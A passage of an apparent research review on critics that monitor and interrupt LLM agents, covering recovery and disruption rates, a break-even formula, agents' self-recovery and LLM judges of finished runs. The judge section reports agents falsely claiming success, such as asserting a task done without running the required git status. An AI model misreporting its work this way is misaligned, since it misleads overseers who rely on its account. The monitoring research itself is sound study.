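| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

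On HotpotQA and GAIA, no version of the intervention beat the unaided agent. MiniMax lost at least 25 points on HotpotQA and 30 on GAIA, while GLM lost less than four on HotpotQA. In ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, the largest gain was 2.8 points, when Qwen received warnings. Vasudev and colleagues treat this gain as evidence that the effect is positive, but not as a precise estimate of its size, because it is close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect. They also write that no intervention did harm in ALFWorld, but three of the twelve results are slightly below the unaided score.

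### The break-even condition

Running the same tasks with and without the critic gives four possible outcomes:

| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without critic | A | C |
| Succeeds without critic | B | D |

C counts the recoveries and B the disruptions. The recovery rate is r = C/(A + C), and the disruption rate, another name for the damage rate, is d = B/(B + D). If p is the share of tasks that fail without the critic, the earlier formula for a correction loop's change in accuracy becomes

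change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Interruption helps when p × r is larger than (1 − p) × d. Adding p × d to both sides gives p × (r + d) > d, and therefore

p > d / (r + d)

As with the invented critic, then, the same recovery and damage rates can help a weak agent and harm a strong one.

In one round with Qwen on HotpotQA, the agent answered 58 of 100 questions correctly without the critic. With the critic, it recovered 7 of its 42 failures (17%) but lost 11 of its 58 successes (19%), a net loss of four questions. At those rates, the critic would improve accuracy only if the agent failed more than 53% of questions without it, and the agent failed 42%.

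In the same round, the system often interrupted runs that would have succeeded, despite the high AUROC. It interrupted the agent at least three times in 78 of the 100 tasks. Only 42 tasks would have failed, so at least 36 of the 58 that would have succeeded were interrupted that often. Most of them still succeeded.

Vasudev and colleagues also report recoveries and disruptions pooled over both question sets, but these counts are hard to reconcile with the success rates. Qwen had 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions, which would be a net gain, yet it did worse with every version of the critic.

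### What a 50-task pilot can show

Before the full ALFWorld test, Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks with Qwen. The agent failed 89% of the time, the recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore

0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%

The 89% failure rate is above the 82% break-even point, so the formula gives a gain. With the unrounded success rate of 10.7%, the gain is 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047, or 4.7 points. The pilot measured the same gain for undoing actions.

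The two numbers match because they come from the same runs and the formula only rearranges the counts, so the match isn't evidence that the formula predicts well. The full run tests it on new tasks. Qwen failed 94% of the 202 tasks unaided, and at the pilot's rates it should have gained about 8 points from interruption. Undoing actions gained only 2.1 points, or 1.1 with corrected probabilities.

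The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three for each task. The agent succeeded in 16 of them unaided. Interruption turned 9 of those successes into failures and 16 of the 134 failures into successes. If both changes were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would still occur by chance in nearly a quarter of such pilots.

The paper recommends that before deployment, developers run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic to estimate the three rates. They should switch the critic on only if the failure rate exceeds the break-even point by a safety margin. The pilot is a good safeguard against serious harm, because a loss of 26 points would show up as about 13 tasks out of 50. It is much less useful for detecting a gain of 2.8 points, which would be only one or two tasks out of 50. Vasudev and colleagues also warn that rates measured on one kind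 of task may not apply to another.

### The ceiling with perfect prediction

A perfect critic would interrupt only runs that were going to fail, so d would be zero and the gain would be p × r. On HotpotQA, Vasudev and colleagues estimate this ceiling at 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Better prediction can't raise the ceiling, which is low because the agents recovered from few of their failures when the system undid an action. A larger critic with 14 billion parameters also didn't predict any better than the small one.

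If a perfect judge picked the better of two complete runs, Qwen would gain 11 points, GLM 6.7 and MiniMax 11. Undoing an action recovered fewer failures than this, even with perfect timing. Similarly, blind resampling often beat local edits in code repair. But two complete runs usually take more compute than one interrupted run, and a real system needs a way to pick the better complete run. Vasudev and colleagues' critic picked the successful run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

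### How much of the harm comes from crude interruptions

Vasudev and colleagues deliberately chose simple interventions and expect that more targeted ones might disrupt less. Their analysis suggests that the interventions were badly timed, since all the losses they traced were in tasks that the unaided agent had solved within its first two steps.

Unaided, Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo", to a question about a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can also mean "ghost man". After three interruptions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the English term. For a question about which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but an interruption led it to search the web. The search triggered another interruption, and Qwen ran out of steps without submitting an answer.

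Missing answers could account for MiniMax's entire 26-point drop in success on HotpotQA, because the share of questions it left unanswered rose by more than that, from 3.3% to 46.1%. Submitting the agent's latest answer when it ran out of steps might have prevented some of the drop.

The critic's choice of when to interrupt seems to have mattered little. In one comparison on HotpotQA, Qwen scored 51% with the critic and 49% with equally frequent random interruptions. Allowing interruptions only after step 5 gave 53%, still below the unaided 57%. In ALFWorld, allowing only late interruptions removed the benefit. Qwen completed 4.3% of tasks with late undoing and 5.8% with late warnings, compared with 5.8% unaided. Early interruptions seem to have lowered scores on HotpotQA but produced the gains in ALFWorld.

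Longer messages didn't reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to replace the standard warning, Qwen's score on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The message template included an instruction to try a different approach, which is bad advice for an agent that already has the right answer.

Some of the smaller losses may not come from the warnings. Qwen scored only 52.0% when the system removed the warning text, although this should have left the agent almost undisturbed. Chance or a side effect of the set-up could explain the remaining gap.

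Two later studies isolated the effect of an interruption by copying an agent's run at one moment and continuing it both with and without the interruption. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this in ALFWorld with Qwen3-14B, using a "refresh" that makes the agent look at its surroundings again. Even this mild interruption, when made immediately, caused 6 failures in 93 tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. On a separate set of 67 tasks, a refresh lowered the success rate by 9 points, and asking the agent to rethink its plan lowered it by 15.

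Refreshing the agent's information selectively reduced the damage considerably. Xiao and colleagues trained a system called CIR to estimate whether the agent had received faulty information, and how likely it was to succeed with and without a refresh. In three quarters of the 300 test runs, they removed an observation or replaced it with an outdated one. CIR refreshed in 16% of the runs and raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. It rescued 11 runs that would have failed and disrupted 2 that would have succeeded.

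These counts give a recovery rate of 11/89, or 12%, the same as in the ALFWorld pilot. But the disruption rate is 2/211, or about 1%, compared with 56% in the pilot. The break-even failure rate is therefore 7%, versus 82% in the pilot.

This comparison favours CIR, because a refresh is well suited to the errors that Xiao and colleagues planted. The agents also differed greatly. With accurate observations, Qwen3-14B completed 81% of the ALFWorld tasks, while the smaller Qwen3-8B completed 6% in the earlier study. The earlier agent was limited to 15 steps and the later one to 64 actions. The high failure rate on ALFWorld in the earlier study therefore partly reflects the agent and its step limit. CIR's advantage over a simpler detector is also uncertain, since a detector that looked only for faulty information and intervened about as often recovered six runs and disrupted none.

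*Sentry* (Ji, Lu et al., 2026) tested more specific help. If the agent has attempted an impossible action, the system prompts it for a valid one. If the agent is stuck in a loop or its reasoning doesn't match what it has observed, the system describes the problem and adds up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. In runs continued from 200 points where the system sent such advice, the agent's final score was higher with the advice than without it in 74 cases, lower in 25, and the same in 101.

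Specific advice helped about three times as often as it harmed, though it still made one run in eight worse. The check on whether the agent needed help was essential. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the average reward was 0.170 without help and 0.468 with the full system. When Ji and colleagues removed the check, the average reward fell to 0.136.

### Errors that agents fix themselves

Without advice, the agents in that experiment still overcame the diagnosed problem in 33.5% of cases. A critic can therefore correctly identify a problem and still trigger a repair the agent didn't need.

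Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents fix their own errors. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 recorded runs of agents that use websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. Of the 1,403 errors, the agents fixed 725 (52%) without outside help.

In one run, an agent on an airline's website had to enter Seattle as the departure airport. It clicked the browser's address bar by mistake and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's website three steps later.

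| | Runs | Errors | Fixed by the agent | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 (web tasks) | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% |

The newer Claude model made fewer errors and fixed a larger share of them, so lasting errors fell from about 105 to 35 per 100 runs. Easier tasks don't explain the difference in the share fixed, because it was about the same on tasks where all three of the first models had made errors. GPT-5's lower figure isn't comparable, because GPT-5 worked on different tasks with different software. Its records also had no screenshots, which may have made some recoveries impossible to confirm.

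The median time from error to recovery was two steps on the desktop and browser tasks in the first three rows, and three steps on the web tasks. The slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps. Agents typically noticed an error after about one step, but the time they then needed to fix it varied much more. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised the error. For example, it might stop switching between two product pages and buy the right product without mentioning that it had been repeating itself.

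A perfect error detector that interrupted at every error in the first three rows would have interrupted 1,202 times, including 659 times when the agent was going to recover anyway. Waiting a few steps would avoid many of these 659 interruptions, but waiting would be a poor policy before a payment or a deletion, which the agent may not be able to undo.

Nobody intervened in these runs, so ReInBench can't show how many of the unneeded repairs would have done damage. It also doesn't show how much each error mattered. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18% when they fixed only some, and 21% when they fixed none. An unfixed error can therefore be harmless to the task, and fixing every marked error doesn't guarantee success.

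Duan and colleagues found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it fixed 76% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. They suggest that agents learn from their own recoveries within a run. But some types of error are easier to fix than others, and an agent that has just fixed an error of an easy type would be likely to fix the next one even if it had learned nothing.

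Agents often recover without help, which also makes some reports of successful intervention hard to interpret. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that sends corrective messages to coding agents. The system resolved 90% of the misbehaviours that required a single intervention, but some of those agents might have recovered without a message. In tests by Ji and colleagues with a small Qwen model, Wink raised the average reward in WebShop from 0.170 to 0.264 but lowered the completion rate on a set of web tasks from 42% to 37%.

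### Predicting whether an agent will recover

If a critic could predict which errors an agent won't recover from, it could interrupt only for those. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to make this prediction from the task and up to five steps, ending with the error. Classifiers trained on earlier runs check the text and screenshots for patterns associated with recovery or non-recovery. A language model separately predicts whether the agent will recover, and ReCoF uses that prediction to set each classifier's weight.

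The table shows the results, in percent, on 238 errors from new tasks. The last two columns compare ReCoF's accuracy with that of a rule that always predicts the agent will recover, which is the more common outcome.

| | Lasting errors identified | Predictions of a lasting error that were right | Accuracy | Always predict recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.7 | 69.6 | 73.8 | 55.8 |
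| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 72.2 | 76.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.9 | 71.1 | 77.1 | 67.3 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, intervening at every error would be unnecessary 63% of the time. Following ReCoF would cut this to about 28%, but the agent would get no help in roughly a third of the cases where it needed some. Asking a language model worked almost as well for this agent, with 76.2% accuracy, but for Kimi K2.5 it was no more accurate than always predicting that the agent would recover.

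These scores assume that something else has already found the error, because Duan and colleagues tell ReCoF at which step it occurred. Predicting that a whole run will fail is a different task, and Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrefixGuard* that such a prediction doesn't show which action needs inspection. Their method, which warns of failing runs, did worse than the simple prompt for all three agents when Duan and colleagues adapted it to predict recovery from single errors.

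ReCoF also doesn't estimate whether help would work. If the agent can't fix an error alone, the available repairs may not fix it either, and choosing a suitable repair is a separate problem. CIR better matches the decision a developer faces because it compares the chances of success with and without help, but it does so for only one kind of help.

### Judging the finished run

When interruption does more harm than good, Vasudev and colleagues recommend running the agent several times and choosing among the finished runs. This choice requires a judge that can recognise success. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs by computer-use agents on the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges read the agent's complete written record but saw only the last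 five screenshots.

The table shows, for some of the judges, the percentage of successful runs they accepted and the percentage of failed runs they caught. The hard set contains 284 of the runs, mostly ones the human annotators had disagreed on.

| | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Successes accepted, hard set | Failures caught, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
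| GPT-5.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 30.2 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 98.8 | 1.5 |

Most judges were too lenient. Across all 27, they wrongly accepted failed runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones, and the strongest judges did so about twice as often. In about two thirds of their mistakes, the judges accepted a task that the agent had left incomplete. GPT-5.2 was an exception to this leniency, with a false repair trigger rate of 27%.

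The judges seem to have relied on the agent's own account. Removing the written record of its thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Showing the judges a different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. An agent that claims success at the end can therefore mislead a judge even when the record contradicts the claim. In one run, the agent claimed to have finished without ever running `git status`, which the task required. In another, a spreadsheet formula returned zero although the cells it referenced contained nonzero values.

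Adding more judges made little difference because they tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote among the best three was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge. In 99% of the runs, at least one judge was right, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

Training made one judge less lenient but also increased its false alarms. Sun and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 97,000 examples whose labels strong judges had agreed on. The model then caught 86% of failed runs, up from 60%, but rejected about 13% of successful ones, up from about 1%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares it judged correctly in each group, rose from 79% to 86%, so it also became better at telling the two apart. In a loop where nearly every run succeeds, the original model could still be the better choice because it rejects fewer successful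 runs.

Judges also became more lenient on long runs. Sun and colleagues combined the results of eight judges on OSWorld, an existing benchmark of desktop tasks. In runs of more than 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed runs they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The true change is somewhat uncertain because the reference verdicts came from OSWorld's automatic checks, which also make mistakes.

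Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to the judges' limited view, since a judge can't confirm every requirement of a long task from the last five screenshots. But when they varied the number of screenshots from 1 to 16 on their own benchmark, accuracy changed by only two or three points, with no trend. More screenshots may therefore not be enough if the judge still relies mainly on what the agent wrote.
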